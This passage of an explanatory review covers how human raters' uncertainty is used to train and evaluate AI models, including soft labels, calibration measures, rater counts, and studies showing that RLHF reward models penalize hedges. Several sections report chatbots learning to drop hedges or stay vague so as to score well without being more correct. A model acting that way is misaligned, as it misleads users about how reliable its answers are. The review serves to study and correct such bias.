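Training on each set of labels gave better results when the test labels came from the same source. A developer who wants to predict people's uncertainty therefore can't assume that another model's uncertainty is an adequate substitute, though Pavlovic and colleagues caution that a better method of generating labels might come closer to people's judgments. The experiment can't show that the raters were right and the classifier wrong, because nobody wrote these digits and so no image had an intended digit.

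Peterson and colleagues had found something similar with photographs. The averaged outputs of all eight networks predicted raters' votes better than any single network trained only on hard labels, with a log score of 0.41 (lower is better). DenseNet did better still, scoring 0.32, after further training on the votes.

### Scoring against the digit the writer meant

The handwritten digits allow a better test because each has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the raters. If someone meant to write a 7 but 70% of raters read it as a 1, a network that matches the raters perfectly will assign a probability of 70% to 1 and at most 30% to 7, the correct answer.

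Pavlovic and colleagues report Brier scores against the original digits in an appendix. Their version sums the squared errors across all the digits, so it runs from 0 to 2, and lower is better. On images that divided the raters, LeNet scored 0.425 after training on the original labels, 0.454 with majority labels and 0.370 with soft labels. On unanimous images it scored about 0.09 with original or majority labels and 0.07 with soft labels. The two smaller networks also did best with soft labels. Training on soft labels therefore improved predictions of what the writer meant as well as predictions of what other raters would see. Because the Brier score combines calibration with discrimination, these figures don't show how much of the gain came from better calibration.

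This seems to conflict with DenseNet's result, where vote shares made the log score slightly worse on held-out CIFAR-10 labels. The networks' accuracy may explain the difference. LeNet had trained on only 2,131 images and got more than a quarter of the ones raters disagreed on wrong, so training on vote shares could correct a lot of unjustified confidence. DenseNet had trained on 50,000 photographs and was rarely far wrong on familiar ones. If this explanation is right, training on raters' doubt helps a model that makes many confident mistakes, but does little good or some harm once the model is better at the task than the raters.

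Medicine could offer similar tests, because doctors' probabilities are a natural training signal and a patient's condition sometimes becomes clear later. Collins and colleagues suggest that soft labels may be especially useful in fields like this, where it is hard to recruit many experts. In de Vries and Thierens's study of urinary tract infections, soft labels helped models reproduce the experts' confidence, but this again shows only agreement with people. Checking whether the confidence was justified would require comparing it with laboratory results for the same patients, which could show that a model had learned the doctors' overconfidence along with their knowledge.

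### Guessing from a sentence

The same problem arises in language tasks, where there is usually no correct answer. In natural language inference, a model reads one sentence and judges whether a second is true. The usual labels are "entailed", "contradicted" and "neutral", and "neutral" includes statements with very different probabilities. If a man is singing into a microphone, "he is performing a song" is very likely true and "he is singing the national anthem in a crowded stadium" is very unlikely, but both count as neutral.

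One way to make finer labels is to collect votes. *Soft Label Memorization-Generalization for Natural Language Inference* (2017) used 1,000 extra labels for each of 180 sentence pairs. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) asked online workers for probabilities instead. Workers marked on a slider how likely the second sentence was, given the first, and each pair's label was the average of two or three answers. This produced labels for 61,597 pairs, over 300 times as many as in the 2017 study, from a broadly similar number of judgments.

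Workers rated five pairs at a time so that they could adjust their answers against each other. The slider had 10,000 steps, with finer steps near 0% and 100%, because people care more about the difference between 0% and 1% than between 50% and 51%. As a result, some labels are implausibly precise. Workers gave an average probability of about 3 in 10 million that a race car sitting in the pits was going fast. No rater can be calibrated at that level, and the number mostly reflects how far people dragged the slider.

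The researchers trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the raters' averages. The table shows the correlation between its predictions and those averages on test pairs.

| Training data | Correlation |
|---|---|
| About 500,000 pairs with ordinary labels, converted to three fixed probabilities | 0.50 |
| 55,517 pairs with raters' probabilities | 0.63 |
| Both | 0.66 |

The probabilities were much more informative per pair, which is unsurprising because the test also used them. Some of what BERT learned had little to do with inference, since a version that saw only the second sentence still reached 0.41. This may be partly because very specific statements, such as the one about the stadium, are usually unlikely whatever comes before them.

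Chen and colleagues also had people rate some of the pairs again. The averages of three new answers had a correlation of 0.70 with the original averages, compared with 0.68 for the best model on the same pairs. The new averages typically differed from the original ones by about 28 percentage points, and the model's typical error was about 26. By this measure, the model predicted the original ratings as well as other people did, mainly because people disagreed so much.

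These figures don't measure whether the probabilities were accurate. For two girls on an amusement park ride, the raters gave a 91% chance that they were screaming and the model gave 8%. The researchers count the model's answer as a failure of common sense, and it probably is, but nobody had checked how often girls on such rides scream. If the true figure is 60%, the raters were 31 points too high, and a model that matched them exactly would be too.

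### Large language models

More recent work trains much larger models on the same ratings. *Always Tell Me The Odds* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses language models' tendency to give a few familiar numbers, such as 10% or 75%, when asked for a probability. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins and trains the model to spread probability over them, with most of it near the target. The answer is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities. If the model puts 60% on the bin centred at 75% and 40% on the bin centred at 65%, the answer is 71%.

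Wang and colleagues train on the raters' probabilities from *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*. They regard human estimates as useful but noisy and scarce, so they add estimates from several language models. Where those models disagree widely, another model judges their reasoning, and estimates with better reasoning get more weight. A third kind of training data consists only of judgments about which of two statements is more likely, which are easier to obtain than numerical probabilities.

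In tests, the resulting models were much better than earlier ones at matching human and model estimates, ranking statements by plausibility, and making decisions that combine several probabilities. This is good evidence for the method as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the human ratings contributed. The researchers also trust the language models' estimates more when they agree with each other, partly because estimates that agreed tended to be closer to human ratings. This check would easily miss a mistake that people and models share.

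Developers can also train a chatbot-style model to state a confidence that reflects how much people disagree. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) describes such a method for judgments with two possible labels. The model is trained to give the majority's answer, a reason, and a confidence score based on the share of raters who chose that answer. If 6 of 10 raters chose it, the target confidence is 60%. Another model, GPT-4o, drafts the reasons from the raters' votes, and people check them.

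A score that reflects the share of raters who agree is useful for subjective judgments, because users can estimate from it how many other people would agree. On factual questions it could mislead, because a user might mistake a 90% share of raters for a 90% chance of being right.

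## Can raters' judgments serve as the standard for testing calibration?

A calibration test needs some answer to count as correct, and many of the experiments that trained models on raters' uncertainty used the raters' most popular answer. When raters disagree, a model that perfectly predicts the share of votes for each answer looks badly calibrated by this standard. Developers can instead compare the model's probabilities with the full distribution of votes, but this requires many raters per item and tests how well the model predicts raters rather than how often it is right.

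### A perfect match with a bad score

In the earlier example, raters split 60 to 40 on every item, and the majority's answer counted as correct. A model that reported 60% therefore looked underconfident by 40 points, an ECE of 0.4. It could reach an ECE of zero only by reporting 100%, which would hide the disagreement.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) showed the same thing with real votes in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*. They used ChaosNLI, in which 100 raters judged each item, and built an "oracle" whose predicted probabilities are the raters' vote shares. On one set of sentence pairs the oracle had an ECE of 0.25, while RoBERTa, a language model that got 26% of the pairs wrong, had an ECE of 0.14. The oracle's top answer always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100% and its ECE is the gap between 100% and the winning answer's average vote share, which must have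 been about 75%.

Temperature scaling cut RoBERTa's ECE from 0.14 to 0.03, but the model's average distance from the raters' distribution fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling pulled the worst predictions towards the middle and worsened some that had matched the raters almost exactly.

ECE's arithmetic is sound here, but the right probability depends on the question. In the 60/40 example, it is 100% for "will the majority choose this?" and 60% for "will the next rater choose this?" Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, found that researchers often define calibration in words that fit both questions, such as "the event should occur 70% of the time". They recommend using a model's ordinary output to describe how people would answer and estimating the chance of error separately, for instance with a second model trained to predict the first one's mistakes.

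### A hundred raters per item

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, created ChaosNLI by collecting 100 votes on each of 4,645 items. About two-thirds are sentence pairs from two older collections, SNLI and MNLI, where only three of five earlier raters had agreed on a label. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For one pair, raters judged whether a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones must be listening to music. Three of the first five raters said it followed, but 93 of the next hundred said the first sentence doesn't settle the matter. Nie and colleagues deliberately chose pairs with close votes, so most labels in the older collections are more reliable than these.

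They also had a second group of 100 people judge some of the same items. The KL divergence between the two groups' judgments was about 0.04, where zero is a perfect match. The best models of the time scored 0.47 on the SNLI pairs and 0.67 on the MNLI pairs. Giving each of the three answers a third of the probability would have scored 0.36 on the MNLI pairs, better than any of the models. Those models had learned from hard labels and were far too confident. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) reports that training on the votes themselves lowers the divergence to about 0.14 on a mixture of the two sets.

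### Measuring the distance

A developer could keep ECE and draw one rater's vote at random as the correct answer, which removes the error of 0.4 in the 60/40 example. But ECE averages over items, so if half the items split 80 to 20 and half split 60 to 40, a model that always assigns 70% to the majority answer gets a perfect score without matching the raters on any item.

Baan and colleagues therefore compare the model with the raters one item at a time. Their main measure is the total variation distance,

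distance = ½ Σ |f − p|

where f is the model's probability for an answer and p is its vote share. A model that says 90/10 when raters split 60/40 has a distance of 0.30, and its KL divergence is similar, at 0.31. The two measures come apart when a model almost rules out an answer that many people give. If it says 99/1, the distance rises only to 0.39, but the KL divergence jumps to 1.18. Pavlovic and colleagues used KL divergence instead of ECE for their handwritten digits because ECE looks only at the top answer.

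Another measure compares the entropy of the model's output with that of the votes. It helps find contested items, but a model that gets a 60/40 split backwards still scores perfectly.

The choice of standard can reverse the ranking of models. Kohli trained the same language model on different labels for ChaosNLI's sentence pairs and tested it on pairs it hadn't seen.

| Training labels | ECE against the majority (lower is better) | KL divergence from the votes (lower is better) | Correlation with the entropy of the votes (higher is better) |
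|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels | 0.036 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Label smoothing of 0.3 | 0.099 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
| Raters' vote shares | 0.098 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

Training on hard labels gives by far the best ECE, and label smoothing does as well as training on the raters' votes. The other columns show that only the model trained on votes learned much about which items people disagree on.

### How many raters?

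A vote share from a few raters is a rough estimate. If the true share is p, the typical error with n raters is √(p(1 − p)/n). The table gives examples for a population that would split 60 to 40. The last column shows how far off a model reporting exactly 60% would appear to be, only because the sample of raters is small.

| Raters | Typical error of the vote share | Chance that the less popular answer leads (ties split evenly) | Apparent distance of a perfect model |
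|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 22 points | 32% | 0.17 |
| 10 | 15 points | 27% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 11 points | 19% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 5 points | 2% | 0.04 |

With few raters, the distance also favors overconfident models. Suppose the population would split 90 to 10. A panel of five votes unanimously for the majority answer 59% of the time, so a model that gives that answer 100% has an average distance of 0.10 from the panel's vote, while one that gives it the correct 90% has 0.12. The distance is therefore not a proper scoring rule when the target is a handful of votes, although Baan and colleagues call it one. A developer with few raters should use the Brier or log score instead, because reporting the correct probability then gets the best expected score even with one vote per item.

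The number of raters needed depends on the purpose. For training, Kohli found that about 10 raters per item gave most of the possible improvement in KL divergence. The correlation with the votes' entropy kept improving until there were somewhere between 20 and 50 raters. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) concludes that 20 raters are enough to estimate how polarized raters are.

In simulations based on real datasets, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024) found that, for many common measures, even 5 to 10 responses per item are too few to decide reliably which of two models is better. With a fixed budget, having as many as 100 raters judge fewer items could give more reliable results. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounted for each rater's habits across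 items, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100 on a chatbot safety dataset and from 9 to 20 on a toxic comments dataset.

### How well do models predict disagreement?

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes the largest recent comparison, a competition in which fifteen teams tried to predict the spread of raters' answers on four datasets. The baseline gave every item the most common distribution in the training data. For the two datasets with rating scales, the score was the average number of scale points by which a prediction misplaced the probability, so predicting a 5 when the raters chose 6 counted as a smaller error than predicting a 1. For the other two datasets, the score was the sum of the errors on each label.

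| Task | Raters per item | Best score (lower is better) | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm, rated from 1 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 0.75 | 1.17 |
| Irony, yes or no | about 5 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 0.98 | 3.23 |
| Sentence inference | up to 4 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The irony score of 0.42, an error of about 21 points on each label, may be better than it looks. With five raters, even a perfect model would be off by 12 to 17 points on items that split between 60/40 and 90/10. One of the two teams that tied for first place on this dataset trained its model to minimise the same distance that the score measures, which may have made the model's predictions overconfident.

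The large gains in the last two rows came from datasets in which the same four people labelled every item. The three best systems overall predicted each rater's answer separately and then added the answers up. Every rater in the test data had also appeared in the training data, so the results show that models can learn the habits of particular people, but not how well they would predict the answers of a new group of raters.

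Language models do worse when they haven't been trained on the raters' votes. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models what share of raters would call a post hateful, find an emotion in it, or prefer one chatbot reply to another. On contested items, where between a third and a half of raters were in the minority, the average error ranged from 19 to 29 percentage points, depending on the task and the method. Always answering 50% would have been off by at most 17 points. That strategy works only because the researchers had already selected the contested items, but the comparison shows how far the models were from recognising them.

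Models trained to reason with rewards for verifiably correct answers outperformed their ordinary counterparts in only 18% of comparisons on contested items. Ni and colleagues read some of the reasoning and found that it mostly relied on the assumption that all raters would apply the guidelines in the same way.

Reasoning can help, though. Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, compared seven reasoning models before and after they reasoned about ChaosNLI items. Reasoning brought nearly all of them closer to the raters' distribution, sometimes even when their accuracy fell. This is compatible with Ni and colleagues' result, because they compared differently trained models, while this study compared each model with itself. When the researchers gave one model another's reasoning, that reasoning almost entirely determined the top answer, but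 how closely the overall distribution matched the raters' still depended mostly on the model receiving it.

### Declining to answer

A system can also use expected disagreement to decide when to abstain. *CROWD-CALIBRATOR* (Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2024) combines a hate-speech classifier with an estimate of how a crowd would vote. The estimate comes from small models that each imitate one rater who had labelled more than 2,000 posts. The system abstains if the classifier's probabilities are far from the estimated votes. With this rule alone, it would still classify a post on which both were at 55%, so the researchers added the classifier's entropy to the abstention score.

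The simpler alternative is to abstain whenever the classifier's confidence is below a threshold. The table compares the two methods by their average accuracy over all rates of abstaining.

| Test set | Confidence threshold | Crowd-Calibrator |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, same sources as the training data | 93% | 93% |
| Hate speech, Davidson collection | 70% | 72% |
| Hate speech, Founta collection | 77% | 79% |
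| Hate speech, HateCheck collection | 57% | 73% |
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs | 81% | 86% |

Estimating the crowd's judgments didn't help on familiar posts. It helped on the three unfamiliar collections, but Khurana and colleagues report results for whichever group of imitated raters worked best on each, which inflates the results. The ChaosNLI result is more convincing because the estimate came from 100 votes per item. At 90% accuracy, the system could answer about 36% of the pairs, compared with 8% for the confidence threshold. Accuracy in every test meant agreement with the label supplied with the data, usually a majority vote. The tests therefore show that the method avoids some conflicts with the majority, but they can't show that the majority was right about a contested post.

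### Careless votes and checkable facts

Testing a model against raters' votes makes sense only if the votes vary because of the items themselves, but some of the variation comes from carelessness. Nie and colleagues screened their raters unusually strictly. About 40% of applicants to judge the sentence pairs failed an entry test, and roughly one item in ten was a hidden check with a clear answer. Even so, the remaining raters gave the expected answer on only about 92% of the clear items. If raters make mistakes as often on other items, a model that correctly reports 99% confidence on a clear item will look overconfident.

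The close match between the two groups of 100 raters doesn't rule out mistakes, since a steady rate of them would appear in both groups. Asking raters to defend their answers is a better check. For VariErr, the source of the competition's inference data, four raters labelled 500 sentence pairs, explained each label, and later judged whether each explanation was valid. A label that its own rater later rejects is probably a mistake. The competition used only the first round, so its standard still includes such mistakes.

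A pooled vote can also misrepresent every rater. If half the raters find a kind of joke offensive and the other half never do, a model that assigns a 50% probability to "offensive" matches the pooled vote but not the judgments of either group.

The objection is much stronger when there is a fact to check. Suppose 70% of raters say that potatoes are native to Ireland and 30% say Bolivia. A model that gives Ireland 70% has a KL divergence of zero from the raters, while a model that gives Bolivia, the correct answer, 99% has a very poor score of 2.6. Even without a common misconception, raters may be answering a question other than how probable the claim is. The 93 raters who said that headphones don't settle whether the woman is listening to music weren't putting the chance of music at 7%.

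The right standard therefore depends on what the model's number is supposed to predict.

| The number should predict | Standard | Suitable measure |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a factual answer, diagnosis or program is correct | The checked outcome | ECE with the Brier or log score |
| How a moderation team will rule under one set of guidelines | The team's final ruling | ECE with the Brier or log score |
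| How people will read or react to something | Vote shares, ideally from 20 or more raters | KL divergence, or the Brier or log score against single votes |
| How unsure a person will feel | That kind of person's stated probabilities | Average error, item by item |

### Stated probabilities as the standard

Researchers have used stated probabilities as a standard much less often than votes. The main examples are the sentence pairs of *Uncertain Natural Language Inference* and the small test against CIFAR-10S labels. Pavlovic and colleagues' standard for the digits nearly qualifies, since it includes raters' "unsure" answers. The competition's rating scales don't qualify, because a 3 for sarcasm means a reply is mildly sarcastic, not that it has some chance of being sarcastic.

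Stated probabilities can record doubt that votes miss. In ChaosNLI, for instance, raters who felt uncertain were instructed to pick the best category anyway. But probabilities averaged over only a few raters are noisy. In *Uncertain Natural Language Inference*, new averages from three raters typically differed from the original ones by about 28 points, so a model could closely match the first set and look badly wrong against the second. Using stated probabilities as the standard also builds the raters' own miscalibration into the test. Before using them to test a model's confidence about facts, a developer would have to compare them with verified answers, and could then test the model on those answers directly.

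## What do preference ratings teach a model about expressing doubt?

Raters who compare chatbot answers rarely state a probability, but the chatbot learns from their choices how sure to sound, because hedges such as "probably" are part of the answers they judge. Raters seem to reject hedged answers only slightly more often than unhedged ones, but reward models penalize hedges heavily, even when the hedged answer is right and the unhedged one is wrong.

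### From choices to wording

In RLHF, a reward model learns from many choices between replies such as "That is a truck" and "That is probably a truck". It gives each reply a score r, and training adjusts the scores until this formula, the Bradley-Terry model, fits the raters' choices as well as possible:

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Even a weak preference among raters can remove most of a chatbot's hedges. If raters choose the plain reply over the hedged one 55% of the time, the plain reply's score is about 0.2 higher. Training the chatbot on these scores can enlarge the preference, as in the example of distressed raters. With the same penalty for moving away from its starting point (λ = 0.1), the odds of a hedge fall by a factor of e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. A chatbot that hedged 20% of its replies before training would hedge about 3% afterward.

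Ratings could in principle teach a chatbot to hedge in the right places, but only if raters can spot its errors. If the chatbot is describing a photograph of a van, a rater who knows it is a van should prefer "probably a truck" to "a truck", and the reward model could learn to favour doubt about photographs of that kind. A rater who can't spot the error notices only that one reply sounds surer. That rater prefers the surer reply whether it is right or wrong, so training removes hedges from right and wrong answers alike.

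### A small bias in the data, a large one in the reward model

Zhou and colleagues, whose trivia game showed that people treat plain answers as confident, also looked for the source of models' overconfidence. They counted hedges and emphatic expressions of certainty in four preference datasets that OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, had used to train a reward model.

| Wording | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts |
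|---|---|---|
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe") | 4.47% | 5.02% |
| Emphatic ("I'm 100% certain") | 2.72% | 2.95% |

Hedged and emphatic wording were both slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct pairings, raters chose emphatic texts less often than plain ones. They chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against doubt but not in favour of certainty.

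The reward model showed a far stronger pattern than the raters did. Its average score was 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for emphatic ones and −1.86 for hedged ones. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged statements implies that raters would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. If "9% less often" means a split of 54.5% to 45.5%, the raters' actual choices correspond to a score gap of only about 0.18.

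The two gaps aren't fully comparable. The reward model scored a question about a capital city followed by only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", without the city's name. Its training data can't have contained many fragments like that, so the scores may exaggerate the penalty on complete answers.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) offers more evidence that reward models can depart a long way from raters' preferences. The researchers rewrote answers to make them longer, more flattering, vaguer, more like a list or fuller of jargon. On average, these features had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive one with a reward model's (0.36). The study didn't test hedges, but the reward models favoured vague answers much more than people did. This may be because vague claims are hard to prove wrong, so raters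 had seldom marked them down. A chatbot trained on these reward models' scores could learn to avoid errors by being vague while still sounding sure.

### Were the hedged answers simply worse?

The audit didn't check the quality of the texts, and people and models tend to hedge when they are likely to be wrong. In a separate test by Zhou and colleagues, nine models from 2023 answered multiple-choice questions and were right 53% of the time when they sounded certain, but 32% when they hedged.

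Raters who ignored wording, always chose a right answer over a wrong one, and otherwise chose at random would pick the hedged answer over the confident one only about 40% of the time at those accuracies. That gap is bigger than the one the audit found, so the audit can't show that raters dislike hedges in themselves.

When raters reject hedged answers more often than others, the reward model learns to associate hedging with rejection, even if the raters had other reasons for rejecting those answers. The chatbot can then earn a higher score by dropping the hedge without correcting the answer.

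In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked at a wider range of preference data. They trained a neural network to find recurring differences between paired answers, then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of being preferred, holding length constant. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, so factual accuracy should matter less in their results.

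| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| Reddit | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 points |
| PRISM | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 points |
| Community Alignment | Says the answer depends on preferences and circumstances | +1 point |

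The penalty in the first row is larger than the one in the audit, although HH-RLHF was one of the audit's four datasets. This may be partly because the feature combines hedging with deflecting. "I think it's a truck, but the photo is blurry" and "What do you think it is?" both avoid a flat answer, but only the first is useful. The other rows show that raters don't always prefer definite answers. On PRISM, whose conversations often concern contested topics such as abortion and religion, raters marked definite answers down. A model trained on a mixture of these datasets therefore gets conflicting lessons about expressing doubt.

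### Confident answers hide their errors

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers by instructing models to respond either "in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way" or authoritatively. Raters did not see the instruction. One group scored the quality of each answer from 1 to 5, another marked its errors, and a third scored how assertive it was. The researchers also checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves.

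Raters missed factual errors in general, but they missed more in assertive answers and fewer in cautious ones. They also marked more factual errors in the cautious answers than in answers with no instruction about tone. But the researchers' own check found fewer errors in the cautious answers, which tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong. This comparison is better evidence of bias than the audit because the researchers and raters judged the same texts.

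The results for overall quality are harder to interpret. Assertiveness and quality had a correlation of 0.68, but Hosking and colleagues point out that good answers may seem more assertive. The instructions also changed more than the tone. Refusals rose from 3.5% with no instruction to 24% with the cautious one, and some of the remaining answers were plainly less helpful. Asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make ordinary gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down because it is unhelpful, not because it expresses doubt.

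In an earlier part of the study, factual errors also had little influence on the quality scores, while refusing to answer lowered them the most. A chatbot trained on such scores would gain more by attempting every question than by getting its facts right.

Hosking and colleagues found signs of this kind of training in Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF. It sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command model at the same level of quality. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers call the finding preliminary. The comparison does show that an answer can score well without sounding especially sure.

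### The same answer with different confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested how stated confidence affects a reward model's score when the answer stays the same. They took pairs of better and worse answers and made two copies of each answer, adding a line that stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. One copy stated a confidence of at least 7 and the other 3 or less. The reward models consistently scored the more confident copy higher, even for the worse answers.

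In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with hedges on five reward models, including the top model on a leading benchmark. Each model scored a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question. The researchers then added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the correct one. The table shows how often the correct answer got the higher score, averaged over four sets of questions. The last column shows the result after a correction to the reward model.

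| Reward model | Correct answer plain | Correct answer hedged | Hedged, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 73% | 46% | 72% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 76% | 53% | 74% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 75% | 52% | 75% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 59% | 28% | 60% |
| DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 49% |

The hedge lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. A reward model can reasonably score a correct plain answer above a correct hedged one, because a direct answer is more useful when it is right. But with the hedge, two of the three larger models did little better than chance and the third did worse. DeBERTa, the reward model that Zhou and colleagues also tested, lost the least accuracy, but only because its accuracy was already near chance when both answers were plain.

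The reward models also penalized hedges on wrong answers, where expressing doubt is clearly better. On a broad test of academic knowledge, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, gave the hedged version of a wrong answer a higher score only 2.4% of the time.

### Removing the penalty

The correction in the last column works on the reward model's activations, the list of numbers that represents an answer just before the model scores it. Fein and colleagues averaged these lists over many hedged answers and over the same answers without the hedge. The difference between the two averages gives a direction p, scaled to length 1, that represents hedging. They then removed the part of each answer's activations h that lies along it:

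h_new = h − (p · h) p

Two answers whose activations differ only along p now get the same score. The correction needs no retraining, and the models' average accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1%.

The correction also made the scores depend more on whether doubt was appropriate. On one set of questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had almost always scored a correct answer higher without the hedge. After the correction, it did so 74% of the time when it ranked the correct answer above the wrong one, but only 23% of the time when it ranked the wrong answer higher. Removing the general penalty on hedging seems to have let the scores reflect the reward model's own uncertainty.

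The same correction was less reliable for stated confidence. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers, noted which level each reward model scored highest, and measured how well that level correlated with whether the model had picked the right answer. The correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B, presumably because it also removed useful information. A developer would therefore have to test the correction on each reward model before relying on it. Fein and colleagues didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores, so their results don't show that one would hedge in better places.

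Leng and colleagues did train chatbots with two corrections of their own. One retrains the reward model to favour high confidence on the answers that raters chose and low confidence on those they rejected. The other adjusts the score during training:

new score = r + 2 × (r − m) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the answer's score without the confidence line, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 1, an answer that scores 1.5 gets 1.9 when the chatbot states 90% confidence and 1.1 when it states 10%. An answer that scores 0.5 gets 0.1 at 90% confidence and 0.9 at 10%, so high confidence raises the score only when the answer is better than average.

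The table shows how one small model, Llama3-8B, did on a test of common sense. For AUC, higher is better and 0.5 is guessing.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| RLHF that sometimes asks for a confidence | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
| The same with a retrained reward model | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| The same with adjusted scores | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

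The mechanism is clearest in the third row, where the chatbot was asked to state its confidence during training and an uncorrected reward model scored its replies. Its accuracy and ECE added up to almost 100%, so it must have claimed nearly full confidence almost every time. That would also explain why its confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones.

Both corrections greatly reduced the ECE, but the AUC never rose above its level before RLHF. The chatbot became less confident overall without getting better at distinguishing its wrong answers from its right ones. The adjusted score is also not a proper scoring rule, because it is linear in s. The highest-scoring report is therefore always 0 or 10, even when 7 would be accurate. Both corrections also depend on which answers raters prefer or reward models score highly, so they still reward high confidence in convincing errors.

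If a developer removes the penalty on hedges, the model may hedge too much instead. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, penalizes hedges because a model could otherwise raise its score from the automated judge by hedging systematically. Each caption can include a certain number of hedges, such as "possibly" and "seems", without penalty, and longer captions can include more. Each hedge beyond that limit cuts the reward by about 10%, and five cut it by 39%. This limits how often a model hedges, but the penalty is the same whether the hedged claim is right or wrong.

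### How often models hedge their errors now

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) measured how five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 and gpt-oss-120b, hedge without being asked to. The models answered 142 factual questions, each posed once in full and once with a key detail missing, such as the name of the chief whose tribe the question asks about. Overall, 75.3% of wrong answers contained no hedge, and the rate for individual models ranged from 60.8% to 82.5%.

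Only 2.1% of wrong answers used emphatic words such as "definitely". The other unhedged wrong answers were plain statements or had mild qualifiers such as "likely". This fits the preference data, where raters favoured plain wording over both hedged and emphatic wording. The 75.3% figure would be somewhat lower if "likely" were counted as a hedge.

Hedged answers were somewhat more likely to be wrong. Models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged ones. But the AUC was only 0.56, so the wording was a poor guide to which answers to check.

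The versions with a missing detail were a harder test, because a model that answers one has to guess what the question is about. The models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. When they answered, they were wrong 52% of the time, compared with 39% on the complete versions. Yet they hedged their wrong answers at about the same rate on both kinds of question (27% and 22%, a difference that could be due to chance).

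The study didn't include the leading commercial models, so these figures may not hold for them. Its instructions asked for concise answers, which may have discouraged hedges, and some of its questions came from a test designed to mislead. The study also doesn't show that preference ratings caused the missing hedges, since training that rewards only correct answers also encourages confident guessing. Zhou and colleagues offer more direct evidence on the cause. In the GPT-3 family, the original model and a version trained on example answers hedged more often than they expressed certainty, while the version trained with RLHF did the reverse.

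## Does it help to record how sure raters are of their preferences?

The studies below barely test whether recording raters' confidence would help. When raters compare two chatbot replies, many forms include a question about how much better the chosen one is, but few include one about how sure the rater is. Developers often treat the strength rating as a measure of both. Compared directly with ordinary training, the simplest ways of using strength ratings have improved reward models by roughly one percentage point at best, while a newer method that learns what each rating means cut one model's errors by about a third.

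### What a choice reveals

Most reward models rely on the Bradley-Terry model from the previous section, which has a shorter form:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When two replies have equal scores, the formula gives a 50% chance that a rater prefers one reply over the other. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring reply a 73% chance of being preferred, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change these probabilities, so a score is meaningful only relative to another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that developers collect comparisons because a rater may not know whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1, but may confidently pick the better of two. It also notes that the formula assumes preferences are more reliable when the gap is larger.

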